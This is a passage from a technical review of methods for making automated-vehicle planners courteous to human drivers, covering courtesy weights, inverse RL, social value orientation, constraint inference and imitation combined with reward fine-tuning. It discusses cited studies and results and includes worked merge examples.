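All these "humans" were programs that optimized an objective the robot car knew exactly. A real car would have to estimate a driver's objective, and where the estimate was wrong, it would misjudge how its actions inconvenience the driver. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, warn that the simple models common in this field, including ones that treat drivers as optimizing a reward, are known to misrepresent how people drive.

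The planner by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, which Sun and colleagues build on, was tested with real drivers. Two people at a time drove in virtual reality and met at a highway merge. Each drove 40 trials, half of them against the planner, though they believed they were always facing each other. They pressed buttons on the steering wheel to report how safe they felt, and eye tracking recorded how often they checked on the other car. These measures revealed differences in the drivers' experience that collision counts can miss. They could also help check a courtesy term by showing whether people feel less safe in encounters where H(r) is high.

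Even a good model of what people want can leave out what they know. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may calculate that the maneuver is safe, but the other driver sees a car appear suddenly. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that computes the risk of each collision, meaning its expected severity, once with the car's uncertainty about other road users and once with their uncertainty about the car. The planner can minimize either risk or the average of the two.

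Over 683 simulated scenarios, averaging lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent compared with the selfish setting, but raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent. At a merge, the averaging car took a narrow gap when the others could predict its path well, and dropped back to a larger gap when they couldn't. The purely altruistic setting had the highest total risk because it exposed the car itself to danger. At junctions where the others were very unsure about the car, the altruistic car covered 11 percent less distance than the selfish one and still ended up 12 percent closer to the nearest vehicle on average.

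The percentages depend on two simplifications. The other vehicles followed fixed paths, so none of them had to brake for the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty about the car by hand, at three levels, because there are hardly any models yet of how people predict an automated car.

### More people than one car can favor

Sun and colleagues studied courtesy towards one driver, and acknowledged that it becomes difficult with many. A designer who adds up the inconvenience of several people has to decide whether to take the maximum with zero before or after adding. Suppose a plan delays one driver by 10 seconds and saves five others 2 seconds each. Adding first makes the differences cancel, so the plan counts as harmless. Taking each person's maximum first counts the savings as zero, so the plan causes 10 seconds of inconvenience.

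Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, add the differences without a maximum. Their cars choose routes through a city rather than gaps in traffic. Each car learns by RL to minimize its own travel time plus a weight times the extra travel time it causes everyone else. To find the extra time, the program reruns the day's traffic without that car, which applies the "robot absent" reference to the whole city.

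One study simulated 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt, 40 percent of them automated. When the automated cars were selfish, the human drivers' trips became 1.66 percent longer than before automation. When the automated cars gave other people's time a weight of 0.1, the increase was 1.06 percent. The automated cars' own trips became 3.74 percent shorter when they were selfish and 3.79 percent shorter with the 0.1 weight. That difference is far smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the safe conclusion is that this much courtesy did not lengthen their trips on average.

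Doubling the weight to 0.2 helped the human drivers by only another 0.1 percentage points, while the automated cars lost 1.3 points and traffic as a whole lost 0.5. This is odd, because a weight of 1 would make a car's reward reflect exactly its effect on total travel time, so raising the weight towards 1 ought to help traffic as a whole. A likely explanation is that learning gets harder, because the travel times of a thousand other vehicles fluctuate for many reasons and a larger weight amplifies those fluctuations in each car's reward.

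The reruns add about 4 million simulations to one training run, so Psarou and colleagues also tried giving the courtesy term only to the automated cars whose routes affected traffic most. Giving it to the most influential 40 percent kept about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers and took 40 percent fewer simulations. But when only the most influential tenth had the term, those cars' trips became 0.18 percent longer than before automation, while the selfish automated cars' trips became 4.21 percent shorter.

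*A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compares five courtesy strategies and finds that courteous vehicles can benefit too, particularly in heavy traffic. No strategy was best on every measure. In moderate and heavy traffic, the Egoism strategy gave better mobility and fairness but worse safety than Altruism at the same level of courtesy.

### Reading the weight off human driving

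A designer who wants a car to be as courteous as people are can use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate λ from recordings of human driving. This is difficult because many objectives explain the same behavior. For example, an objective that scores every path zero makes all driving equally good, so it is consistent with any recording.

Maximum-entropy IRL, the most common solution, assumes that people choose cheaper paths more often but not always. The probability of a path ξ with total cost C(ξ) is

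P(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(−C) over all possible paths and makes the probabilities add up to 1. A path that costs 1 less is about 2.7 times as likely. The program then looks for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. As *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, this comes down to comparing averages. The program adjusts each weight until the model's drivers show as much of each feature (speed, closeness, inconvenience) as the recorded ones.

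Suppose 100 recorded drivers face the merge scene, and 9 take the tight gap, 82 take the wide one and 9 merge behind. They cause an average inconvenience of 1.27. With no weight on courtesy, the model predicts that 72 percent will take the tight gap, 27 percent the wide one and 1 percent will merge behind, for an average inconvenience of 3.9. The program therefore raises the weight until the averages match, at about 0.8, where the model's shares are 9, 82 and 9 percent.

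Sun and colleagues applied this method to 153 lane changes recorded on Interstate 80 in California. They fitted one objective with a courtesy term and one without it to 100 of the lane changes, then used both to plan the other 53. Both objectives included speed, jerk (sudden changes in acceleration), steering rate, distance to the target lane and closeness to other cars. A car can follow infinitely many paths, so they couldn't compute Z by summing over them one by one. They approximated the objective near each recorded path with a quadratic function, which gives a closed formula for Z.

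The objective with the courtesy term fitted the training data better, but adding an adjustable weight almost always improves the fit. On 53 new lane changes, which are a better test, the courtesy term also brought the planned paths closer to the human ones and left a larger gap for the driver behind. Sun and colleagues show both improvements in plots, without a statistical test.

A better fit doesn't prove that drivers intend to be courteous. Someone who leaves a large gap when changing lanes also lowers the chance of getting hit from behind. The objective without courtesy accounts for that danger only through a simple formula for closeness, which ignores how fast the other car is approaching. The courtesy term may partly make up for this, since a fast car behind has to brake harder. Adding courtesy also made the weight on speed about 100 times smaller and the weight on jerk about 100 times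 larger, which suggests that the courtesy term overlaps with other terms in the objective.

Both drivers in a merge usually adjust. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* describes a recorded highway merge in which the highway driver slowed down and the merging driver sped up, then kept accelerating, which helped maintain a safe gap. A driver may slow down like this out of kindness or just to avoid a crash.

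The drivers' motive makes little difference when predicting highway traffic, but it matters when an engineer uses the same courtesy weight, λ, in a different situation. If the drivers on Interstate 80 were trying to avoid damage to their own cars, their λ is a poor guide to how long a car should wait for a pedestrian, who poses no danger to it.

### Courtesy as an angle

Psychologists have a measure of how people weigh their own outcomes against someone else's, called social value orientation. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, brought it into driving. They express it as an angle φ and model each driver as maximizing

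cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other driver's reward

At 0 degrees the driver is egoistic, at 45 degrees both drivers' rewards count equally, and at 90 degrees only the other driver's reward counts. A negative angle means the driver gains from the other's loss. A courtesy weight can't represent this attitude because λ is never negative.

Dividing the formula by cos(φ) gives the driver's own reward plus tan(φ) times the other's. When the maximum in the courtesy term has no effect, the angle φ and the weight λ therefore express the same trade-off, with λ = tan(φ). The merge scene's switching points, λ = 0.25 and λ = 3, correspond to angles of 14 and 72 degrees.

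Schwarting and colleagues estimate the angle while the car is driving. Their program predicts the path another driver would take at each candidate angle and favors the angles whose predictions come closest to the real path. They tested it on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101 and compared it with a model in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes.

| Model of the drivers | Prediction error (simple model = 1) |
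|---|---|
| Others are obstacles | 1.0 |
| Drivers respond to each other, all egoistic | 0.947 |
| Best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Angle updated during the merge | 0.753 |

Most of the improvement comes from the angle, not from modeling drivers as responding to each other. But unlike a personality trait, the angle can change within seconds, so the estimate may describe the current maneuver more than the person. In one merge, the driver in the target lane looked egoistic at two seconds, became more prosocial by five seconds while dropping back, and returned to egoistic once the other car was in. The estimate is also meaningful only while the cars affect each other. In a simulated merge with a true angle of 80 degrees, it was vague beforehand and accurate during the merge, then drifted away from the true value.

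Merging drivers looked more competitive than the drivers around them, and the difference was statistically significant. That may be because competitive people merge more, or because anyone whose lane is ending has to push in. The program can't tell which explanation is right, because it counts any influence missing from its reward model as part of a driver's attitude towards others.

Knowing how selfish or altruistic other drivers are doesn't make a car courteous. In one of Schwarting and colleagues' simulations, the car waits for two egoistic drivers to pass and then turns left in front of an altruistic one. The merging planner in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* speeds up to test how drivers on the main road respond. In one scenario, an aggressive driver refuses by accelerating, so the planner uses its estimate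 of the other drivers to find the one most likely to put up with the inconvenience, and the car merges in front of a more conservative driver farther back.

### Who sets the weight

Neither method determines how courteous a car should be. Sun and colleagues say the weight is hard to set and warn that people may not want a car to have the objective it learns from drivers. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a user could choose the angle, or that the car could become more competitive during merges, as the recorded drivers seem to do. An engineer who chooses the second option is judging that pushing in is acceptable.

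*Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) combines the courtesy term with the angle and limits the angle to between 0 and 45 degrees, so the other driver never counts for more than the car's own passengers. With the invented costs above, this limit rules out one of the three merges. The car would leave a wide gap but never drop back and merge behind, because that takes a weight of more than 3.

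Surveys can at least inform the choice of weight. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) showed a representative sample of people in Germany various traffic situations and asked how an automated car should drive. The driving people preferred differed significantly from simply avoiding collisions, and they were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. This supports giving courtesy a weight above zero, though accepting risk is a different sacrifice from losing time.

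### Learning rules instead of weights

A designer can also avoid choosing a weight by using the constraint inference introduced earlier to find rules that drivers never break. Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the same path probabilities as maximum-entropy IRL but assumes the objective is known. Forbidding a path removes it from Z and makes the remaining paths more probable. The program therefore looks for the rule that removes the most probability without forbidding anything a demonstrator did. It adds one rule at a time and stops when the next rule would barely improve the fit.

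In the merge scene, a ban on the tight merge would remove 72 percent of the probability under the model without courtesy. But the program cannot infer a ban because 9 of the 100 drivers took the tight gap, even though the other 91 avoided it. IRL infers a weight of 0.8 from the same data. Much of courtesy presents the same problem, since most people follow it most of the time but not always. Scobee and Sastry recognize this limitation and suggest relaxing the requirement that no demonstration violate a ban.

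Bans on actions that people rarely choose anyway are also hard to detect. Under the model, only 1 percent of drivers would merge behind even without a ban, so there is about a one in four chance that none of 100 drivers would do it. In a test on a simulated grid, the program missed a forbidden diagonal move for this reason.

Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned an objective from people crossing the empty space, then let the program infer what had changed. It found the obstacle but also marked three empty squares as forbidden. A stricter stopping rule reduces such false alarms but misses more real constraints.

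Inverse constrained RL, which includes work by Anwar and colleagues, extends the idea to settings with too many situations to list. The program trains a policy under its current estimate of the constraint, compares the result with the demonstrations, adjusts the estimate and repeats. Like Scobee and Sastry's method, it generally needs a known reward, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a modified reward can have the same effect as a constraint, so without a known reward the program could mistake a constraint for part of the reward.

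A ban and a penalty can lead to different behavior when waiting becomes more costly. Suppose the wide gap is unavailable and the robot's lane is about to end, so that merging behind now costs 30 instead of 8. A driver with a courtesy weight of 3 takes the tight gap, at a total cost of 19, while a driver who obeys a ban still waits. Researchers can distinguish the two from recordings only if some of the recorded drivers faced a high cost for waiting.

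Trial and error has another drawback on the road, because a program that explores the limits of a norm has to break it. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this with a program that learns from demonstrations how the system moves. The program then generates nearby paths that would have earned more reward, and treats the fact that the demonstrator didn't take them as evidence of a constraint. It can therefore learn that cutting in is wrong without anyone cutting in. The main version still needs a known reward and nearly optimal demonstrators, and the experiments are simulated control tasks, not encounters between drivers.

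*DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) learns a softer kind of limit from drone recordings of real traffic. A function scores how unlike human driving each small movement is, and the planner must keep the score below a threshold. They report that the planner broke the learned limit 0 percent of the time. Because the planner enforces that same limit, this result shows that the optimizer works, not that the car is considerate. The training formula also treats Z as a constant. Taken literally, the formula would give the best result for a function that scores every movement as perfectly human, and the planner could then cut in wherever its fixed safety distance allowed.

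## Starting from human driving and correcting it with rewards

A courtesy weight and a learned rule both depend on a good model of what other people want. An engineer can avoid much of the work of building that model by first training a policy to imitate human drivers, whose habits include leaving gaps and taking turns. A reward then corrects what the policy does badly, but it has to prevent crashes without removing those habits.

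### How a cloned driver drifts

Behavior cloning trains a policy on situations that human drivers got into, but once the policy is driving, its own actions determine the next situation. Suppose that in the merge scene a cloned policy starts to drop back, aiming to end up 5 metres behind the human's car as the recorded drivers did. It brakes slightly too little, so it travels 0.5 m/s too fast for the first second. A person would notice and brake harder, so the recordings contain few cars slightly too far forward and almost none much too far forward. With less and less data to guide the policy, its speed error grows to 1, 1.5 and then 2 m/s. After four seconds the errors add up to 5 metres, which eliminates the gap.

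In everyday traffic, the recordings cover the positions on and around the usual path, so errors stay small and the policy keeps driving like a human. Near-crashes are harder to learn because people rarely have them. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving* that cloning discourages collisions only indirectly, and that the recordings contain few examples of how drivers escape dangerous situations.

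Drift is still a problem for current systems. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model. After training on human recordings alone, the model failed in 91 of 433 test scenes, in 56 of them because it left the road or its route. They then let the model drive through simulated copies of real streets and trained it to steer back from the positions it had reached. Failures fell to about 35.

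*OPTED* (2026) notes that supervision from human recordings becomes more biased the further the policy strays from the recorded path. Gao and colleagues therefore used a program with access to the map to compute a path back to the line the human driver had followed within the lane. This preserves a human habit only in steering. The program never commanded the car to slow down, and the test used log replay, so it couldn't show whether anyone would have had to brake.

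### Waymo's combination of imitation and reward

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, ran the first large test of imitation combined with RL on real human driving. Their policy maximizes

expected discounted reward + w × average log-probability of the recorded human actions

where w is the weight on imitation. The second part is behavior cloning. In situations that the recordings cover, both parts guide the policy, and elsewhere the reward does most of the work. The training program makes one imitation update for every eight RL updates.

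The reward consists of two penalties. One starts when the nearest vehicle is less than a metre away and grows by 1 for every metre closer. The other starts when the car comes within a metre of the road's edge and grows to at most 2. The basic version has no reward for progress, no penalty for elapsed time and no term for traffic rules or other people's braking.

Leaving out speed helps to preserve courtesy. Suppose that people merge ahead 20 percent of the time, and that merging ahead earns 0.04 more discounted reward, as it did under the simple +1 and −1 reward. Ignoring a bonus for varied actions that the training program also uses, the objective is highest when the policy merges ahead this often:

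| Weight on imitation (w) | Merges ahead |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28% |
| 0.04 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 81% |

If both merges earn the same reward, the share stays at 20 percent for any weight above zero. With the penalties Lu and colleagues chose, the rewards are equal as long as each merge leaves more than a metre of space, so the choice between them follows human habit.

Their discount factor was 0.92. If the policy acts 15 times a second, the rate of the recordings, a penalty one second away counts for 29 percent of its full value and one three seconds away for about 2 percent. Because the reward consists only of penalties, with no bonus for arriving early, this steep discounting doesn't encourage haste. But it also does little to teach the policy to slow down early for a distant danger, so the policy has to learn that from the recordings.

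The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and were split into ten-second scenes. Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which scenes would lead to a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove them, then used its scores to rank the scenes by difficulty. The policies below were trained on the hardest 10 percent. The researchers counted it as a failure whenever the car touched another vehicle or left the road.

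| Policy | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Distance compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation practiced in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and RL | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The widely quoted 38 percent reduction, from 4.21 to 2.59 percent on the hardest scenes, compares the combined policy with one that also practices in simulation but learns only to match human driving. Compared with plain behavior cloning, the reduction is 55 percent. Over all scenes, the combined policy did no better than the imitation policy in the second row, and the difference between them is about as large as the variation between training runs. The reward therefore helped mainly where human data was scarce.

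The evidence on human-likeness is much thinner. Lu and colleagues compared how often the policies and the human drivers used each level of acceleration and steering. The policy trained by RL alone swerved and accelerated abruptly, while the combined policy came close to the human pattern. However, a policy that brakes as often as people do but at the wrong moments would produce the same pattern. The combined policy also traveled 12 percent less distance than the human drivers. The study did not measure gaps, yielding or how hard others had to brake. It could not have measured the braking because the other road users were recordings.

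Among 40 failures examined for each policy, the combined policy had 8 light side collisions, compared with 16 for the imitation policy that practiced in simulation. But two other kinds of failure give some reason for concern. The combined policy moved into another lane or merged badly in 7 cases, compared with none for the imitation policy. In 15 cases, a replayed car ran into the combined policy's car after it left the recorded path, compared with 6 for the imitation policy. Some of those 15 are artifacts of log replay, but in others a real driver might have had to brake.

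### Letting a reward choose among human movements

Another way to preserve human style is to use the reward to choose between movements without changing them. In *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020) trained one policy to imitate a timid driver and another to imitate an aggressive one, then used RL to train a controller that switches between them. The controller loses some reward at every time step and far more for a collision.

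In one scene, the car tries to merge in front of a driver who may speed up to close the gap. A person recorded the demonstrations for this scene by driving it both timidly and aggressively in a simulator. In the other four scenes, the timid and aggressive drivers followed hand-written rules, so any human style there came from the programmers.

Forty-nine people rated examples of the merge on a seven-point scale. They preferred the switching policy to either style alone and to a policy cloned from a mixture of the two. However, they rated the merges as spectators, not as the driver in the next lane. The controller usually chose the timid style where a collision was likely and the aggressive style elsewhere. If the controller learned that the other driver always brakes, the same reward would favor the aggressive style in the merge.

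Later work divides driving styles more finely. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) sorts simulated drivers into three styles by their recent motion and chooses among three cloned experts within each style. A driver's style therefore depends on how that driver has been moving, whereas Cao and colleagues' controller can change style whenever doing so increases the reward.

In *RIFT*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) start with a cloned planner that proposes many paths and scores each one. They freeze the part that proposes paths and use RL to retrain only the scoring part, rewarding each path based on how much better it does than the other proposals. When they also retrained the proposing part, progress fell by 17 percent and collisions rose slightly.

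Freezing the proposals preserves the shape of each movement, but retraining can still change which one the planner chooses. In the merge scene, the retrained planner could pick the tight merge every time, even though all the proposals might look human. Chen and colleagues also removed the usual KL penalty for departing from the cloned planner, so that users could choose a driving style. With an aggressive reward, which cut the basic collision penalty from 20 to 5 and doubled the reward for speed, cars made 6 percent more progress and had 23 percent more collisions per kilometre, though that increase in collisions is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

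They report better realism, but they measure it by how closely speeds and accelerations follow a bell curve and how close speeds are to a target. Neither measure compares the cars with recorded human driving, so the result is weak evidence that the cars drive like people.

### Rewarding closeness to people

Peng and colleagues used the human recording in the reward. They started with a model that predicts the movements of everyone in a scene, let it generate eight seconds of traffic, and fine-tuned it with RL. Each simulated road user lost reward for its distance in metres from the real one's position at that moment, and more for a collision. The table shows the components of their larger model's realism score.

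| Part of the realism score | Before RL | After RL | Recorded driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0.673 | 0.877 | 1.000 |
| Staying on the road | 0.655 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| Speed | 0.439 | 0.433 | 0.561 |
| Acceleration | 0.241 | 0.220 | 0.330 |
| Distance to nearest object | 0.371 | 0.361 | 0.485 |
| Overall | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.722 |

The overall score rose because the model crashed and left the road less often. Its speed, acceleration and distance from others became slightly less like a human driver's, which a builder who looked only at the bottom row would miss.

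Most of the safety gain came from practice on the model's own mistakes. In a smaller model, the collision score rose from 0.544 to 0.834 with no collision penalty, and to 0.863 with a penalty of 2. Raising the penalty to 10 lowered the score to 0.831, and the average distance from the human path grew from 2.4 to 3.1 metres. Peng and colleagues suspect that collisions are too rare to guide training well, while distance from the human path gives feedback at every step.

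Distance from the recording is a crude measure of human-likeness, however. If the recorded driver merged behind another car, a simulated driver who merges ahead with a wide, considerate gap loses reward for being in the wrong place. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models* (Tian and Goel, 2025) compares driving by its features instead. For each scene, the model generates 64 versions of the traffic. A program ranks them by how closely their collisions, distance from the road edge, clearance, control effort and speed match the recording, allowing for differences in timing. Preference training then makes the 16 closest versions more likely and the 16 farthest less likely, without anyone having to state a preference.

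Realism rose from 0.721 to 0.739. Ranking only by collisions raised it to 0.724, while ranking only by distance lowered it to 0.714 and ranking only by comfort lowered it to 0.705. Most of the gain again came from staying on the road and following the map, where the score rose from 0.815 to 0.867. The score for interactions with others rose from 0.778 to 0.786. The method can also promote only behavior that the model already produces, so if none of the 64 versions waits for a pedestrian, the model cannot learn to wait from the ranking.

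People's stated preferences can serve the same purpose, but it matters which preferences are used. *DriveDPO* (2025) trains a planner to prefer safer paths. It criticizes TrajHF, a method from around the same time, for tuning driving style without explicitly considering safety.

### Safety and human-likeness in the same policy

Few of these projects report both safety and realism before and after RL. *Apollo World* (2026) comes closest among recent work. RL fine-tuning cut its simulated road users' collision rate from 1.51 to 0.60 percent, and they reached their goals slightly more often. However, their average distance from the recorded paths over four seconds rose from 0.74 to 0.78 metres, which cancelled most of the improvement from an earlier round of supervised training. The final realism score was 0.750, but without a score from before RL, it is unclear whether RL lowered it.

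In *RLFTSim*, Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) directly tested how different rewards affect human-likeness. They fine-tuned one cloned traffic model in several ways, including with the realism score itself as the reward. That score is normally one number for a whole group of simulated versions of a scene, which makes it a poor training signal. They therefore rewarded each version by how much the group's score changed when they left that version out.

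| Reward used for fine-tuning | Realism score |
|---|---|
| None (cloned model) | 0.7804 |
| Realism score | 0.7830 |
| Penalties for collisions and leaving the road | 0.7786 |
| The same penalties and distance from the human path | 0.7803 |

The differences are small but clearly larger than the statistical error of about 0.0003. Training on safety penalties alone made the traffic less humanlike, and adding a term for distance from the human path only returned it to its original level of realism. Rewarding realism also improved the part of the score that covers interactions between road users, from 0.8032 to 0.8070.

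A lower realism score doesn't always mean that a policy drives less like a human. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which measurement noise made a recorded car appear to hit the edge of the road. A policy that stayed clear of the edge scored lower than one that copied the error. The benchmark's organizers planned to revise the score. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that the score is only a stand-in for realism, and that training directly on it makes it less useful as an independent test.

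*Apollo World* and *RLFTSim* both train simulated traffic. Papers on planners for the robot car itself usually report only task scores, which can rise as the driving becomes less human. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) runs imitation and RL in parallel instead of one after the other, and raises a planner's score on a driving benchmark from 84.3 to 89.6. In one example, the human driver brakes for an obstruction, while the trained planner changes lanes to keep moving. That lane change may be considerate, depending on the traffic in the other lane.

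More human data sometimes works better than a reward. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses recordings of moments when a person took over from the automated system, which supply some of the near-crashes missing from ordinary driving. Imitating these takeovers raised success in five kinds of difficult scene to 75.3 percent, compared with 71.9 percent for optimizing predefined objectives. Optimizing the objectives did slightly better when the car met oncoming traffic, which is relatively predictable. *GGDriver* (2026), a planner trained only by imitation, outscored several RL-trained planners on a Waymo test set, but it succeeded in only 45 percent of cases in a separate test where it controlled the car.

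Practice in simulation can also fail to carry over to a real car. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a full-size car with a pedestrian dummy on a track. The original planner got past the dummy safely in 1 of 5 trials, a version with further training on fixed observations in 4, and one that practiced in simulation in 2. Five trials are too few for a firm comparison. The simulated practice may have overemphasized the first point of the planned path at the expense of the rest.

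### Choosing the reward, the weight and the stopping point

The evidence favors a reward with few terms that covers what the recordings lack, mainly collisions and leaving the road. Lu and colleagues had fewer failures when the penalty grew as the car neared an obstacle than when it applied only on contact. They also found that a small reward for progress made the car cover more ground with little loss of safety, while a large one made it drive worse.

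*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes good driving as a balance of collision avoidance, staying on the road, passenger comfort and progress. That list omits inconvenience to other people, so a builder who rewards progress should check whether the car has started to merge ahead of others more often than human drivers do, and add a courtesy term to the reward if it has.

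The weight on imitation can't be copied from another project because it depends on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the weight must also rise tenfold to keep the same balance. Lu and colleagues tried weights across several orders of magnitude and got the fewest failures with intermediate ones. The best weight for courtesy may differ, so a builder should plot gaps and yielding, as well as failures, against the weight.

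Fine-tuning can be brief. Ahmadi and colleagues made one pass through the data and aimed for a KL divergence of 0.01 from the cloned model. If that limit applied to the merge decision alone, a policy that had merged ahead 20 percent of the time could increase that to about 26 percent. Tian and Goel found that realism eventually fell as their model moved further from the original, and fell sooner with few training rankings. Gao and colleagues got no measurable benefit from longer training. A sensible stopping point is the last saved version before the scores for speed, acceleration or distance to others start to fall on held-out scenes, even if collisions are still decreasing slightly.

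| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Far more failures in rare scenes than in ordinary ones | Imitation dominates | More hard scenes, or more weight on the reward |
| Small errors that grow until the car leaves its lane or loses its gap | Training only on recorded situations | Training on situations the policy gets itself into |
| Many light side collisions | No explicit penalty for contact | A penalty that starts before contact |
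| Swerving and abrupt acceleration | The reward dominates | More weight on imitation |
| Much less distance covered than human drivers | Safety penalties without a reward for progress | A small reward for progress |
| More merges ahead than people make in the same scenes | Too much reward for speed or progress | A smaller reward for progress, or a courtesy term |
| Fewer collisions, but less human speeds and gaps | Too much fine-tuning | An earlier saved version |

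## Training on reward while staying close to human driving

Each round of reward training can overwrite some of a cloned driver's human habits, so engineers who fine-tune a clone have to stop early. They can train for much longer if they keep a frozen copy of the clone and penalize the policy for departing from it. The penalty is as strong at the end of training as at the start, so the policy can practice for billions of steps without losing the human habits entirely.

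### The recipe

The version that Cornelisse and colleagues published in 2026 has five steps.

1. Choose a small set of recordings. They used 200 Waymo scenes of nine seconds each, 30 minutes in all, and copied only the car that carried the sensors, because its recorded path is usually the most accurate.
2. Turn the recordings into actions. For each tenth of a second, work out how far the car moved forward and sideways and how much it turned, then round each number to the nearest value the policy can choose.
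3. Train a network to give these actions a high probability. Stop when its predictions for unseen scenes no longer improve, and freeze it as the anchor.
4. Start a new policy that acts at random, and let it control every road user in the simulator. Give it the simple +1 and −1 task reward.
5. In every situation the policy gets into, give the anchor the same observation and compute the KL divergence between the two sets of action probabilities. Multiply it by a weight, here 0.075, and add it to the loss that the training program minimizes.

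One run covers 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and takes 15 hours on a consumer graphics card.

The penalty applies in the situations the policy visits, even if they aren't in the recordings. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) explains that minimizing the KL divergence between an expert and a policy over recorded situations is the same as behavior cloning. When a car drifts into an unrecorded situation, cloning offers no direct guidance, but an anchor still gives a probability for every action. These probabilities become less reliable the more the situation differs from those in the recordings.

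### Which distribution comes first

The KL penalty has two versions. KL(anchor, policy) weights by the anchor's probabilities, and KL(policy, anchor) weights by the policy's. Suppose the anchor yields 90 percent of the time in the merge scene and goes first the other 10 percent. The penalties for various policies, before multiplying by the penalty's weight, are as follows.

| Policy | KL(anchor, policy) | KL(policy, anchor) |
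|---|---|---|
| Yields 90%, goes 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Yields 50%, goes 50% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Yields 1%, goes 99% | 3.82 | 2.22 |
| Never yields | Infinite | 2.30 |
| Yields 81%, goes 9%, and does something the anchor never does 10% of the time | 0.11 | Infinite |

With the anchor first, the penalty for giving up yielding completely is infinite, but the penalty for adding a strange maneuver is small. With the policy first, the penalty for the strange maneuver is infinite, while the penalty for giving up yielding is fixed, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. In practice, neural networks give every action at least a tiny probability, so the infinite penalties become large finite ones.

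In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), Wang, Rahmani and colleagues put the anchor first in the KL divergence because this penalizes a policy for dropping actions that people are likely to take. This order protects courtesy better, since courtesy consists largely of things people usually do. The choice may matter less than the table suggests. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), Jacob, Wu and colleagues used one direction in chess and Go and the other in the board game Diplomacy, and did not find the exact form critical.

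### One merge with an anchor

Going first in the merge scene is worth 0.67 under the simple discounted reward, and yielding is worth 0.55, because the car arrives two seconds later. Without an anchor, the best policy always goes. With the penalty KL(policy, anchor), the best policy maximizes

average value − weight × KL(policy, anchor)

and its probabilities are proportional to

anchor probability × exp(value / weight)

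*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) gives a short proof that rewrites the first formula as a constant minus the weight times KL(policy, target), where the target is the distribution in the second formula. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the target.

Under the anchor, the odds that the car goes are 1 to 9. At a weight of 0.05, the difference in value multiplies those odds by exp(0.12/0.05), or about 11, so they become 11 to 9 and the car goes 55 percent of the time. At a weight of 0.2, the multiplier is about 1.8, and the car goes 17 percent of the time.

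With KL(anchor, policy), the best probability of going, p, solves a different equation: weight × (0.9/(1 − p) − 0.1/p) = 0.12. The table compares the results.

| Weight | Goes first, with KL(policy, anchor) | Goes first, with KL(anchor, policy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% | 93% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 19% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |

Putting the anchor first in the penalty prevents yielding from disappearing at a very small weight, but yielding doesn't stay common. At a weight of 0.05, this penalty leads to more cutting in than the other one. The size of the weight matters more here than the direction of the penalty.

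The formula simplifies driving to a single choice. A real policy chooses a small movement ten times a second, so the penalty builds up over a whole maneuver, and the values of going and yielding change as the copies around the car learn. Some training programs, including Cornelisse and Vinitsky's, also rescale their estimates of how much better one action is than another, so a builder can't put Cornelisse and Vinitsky's weight of 0.06 into the formula. The formula shows how each setting affects the policy, but not how often a trained car will yield.

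### From Diplomacy to thirty minutes of driving

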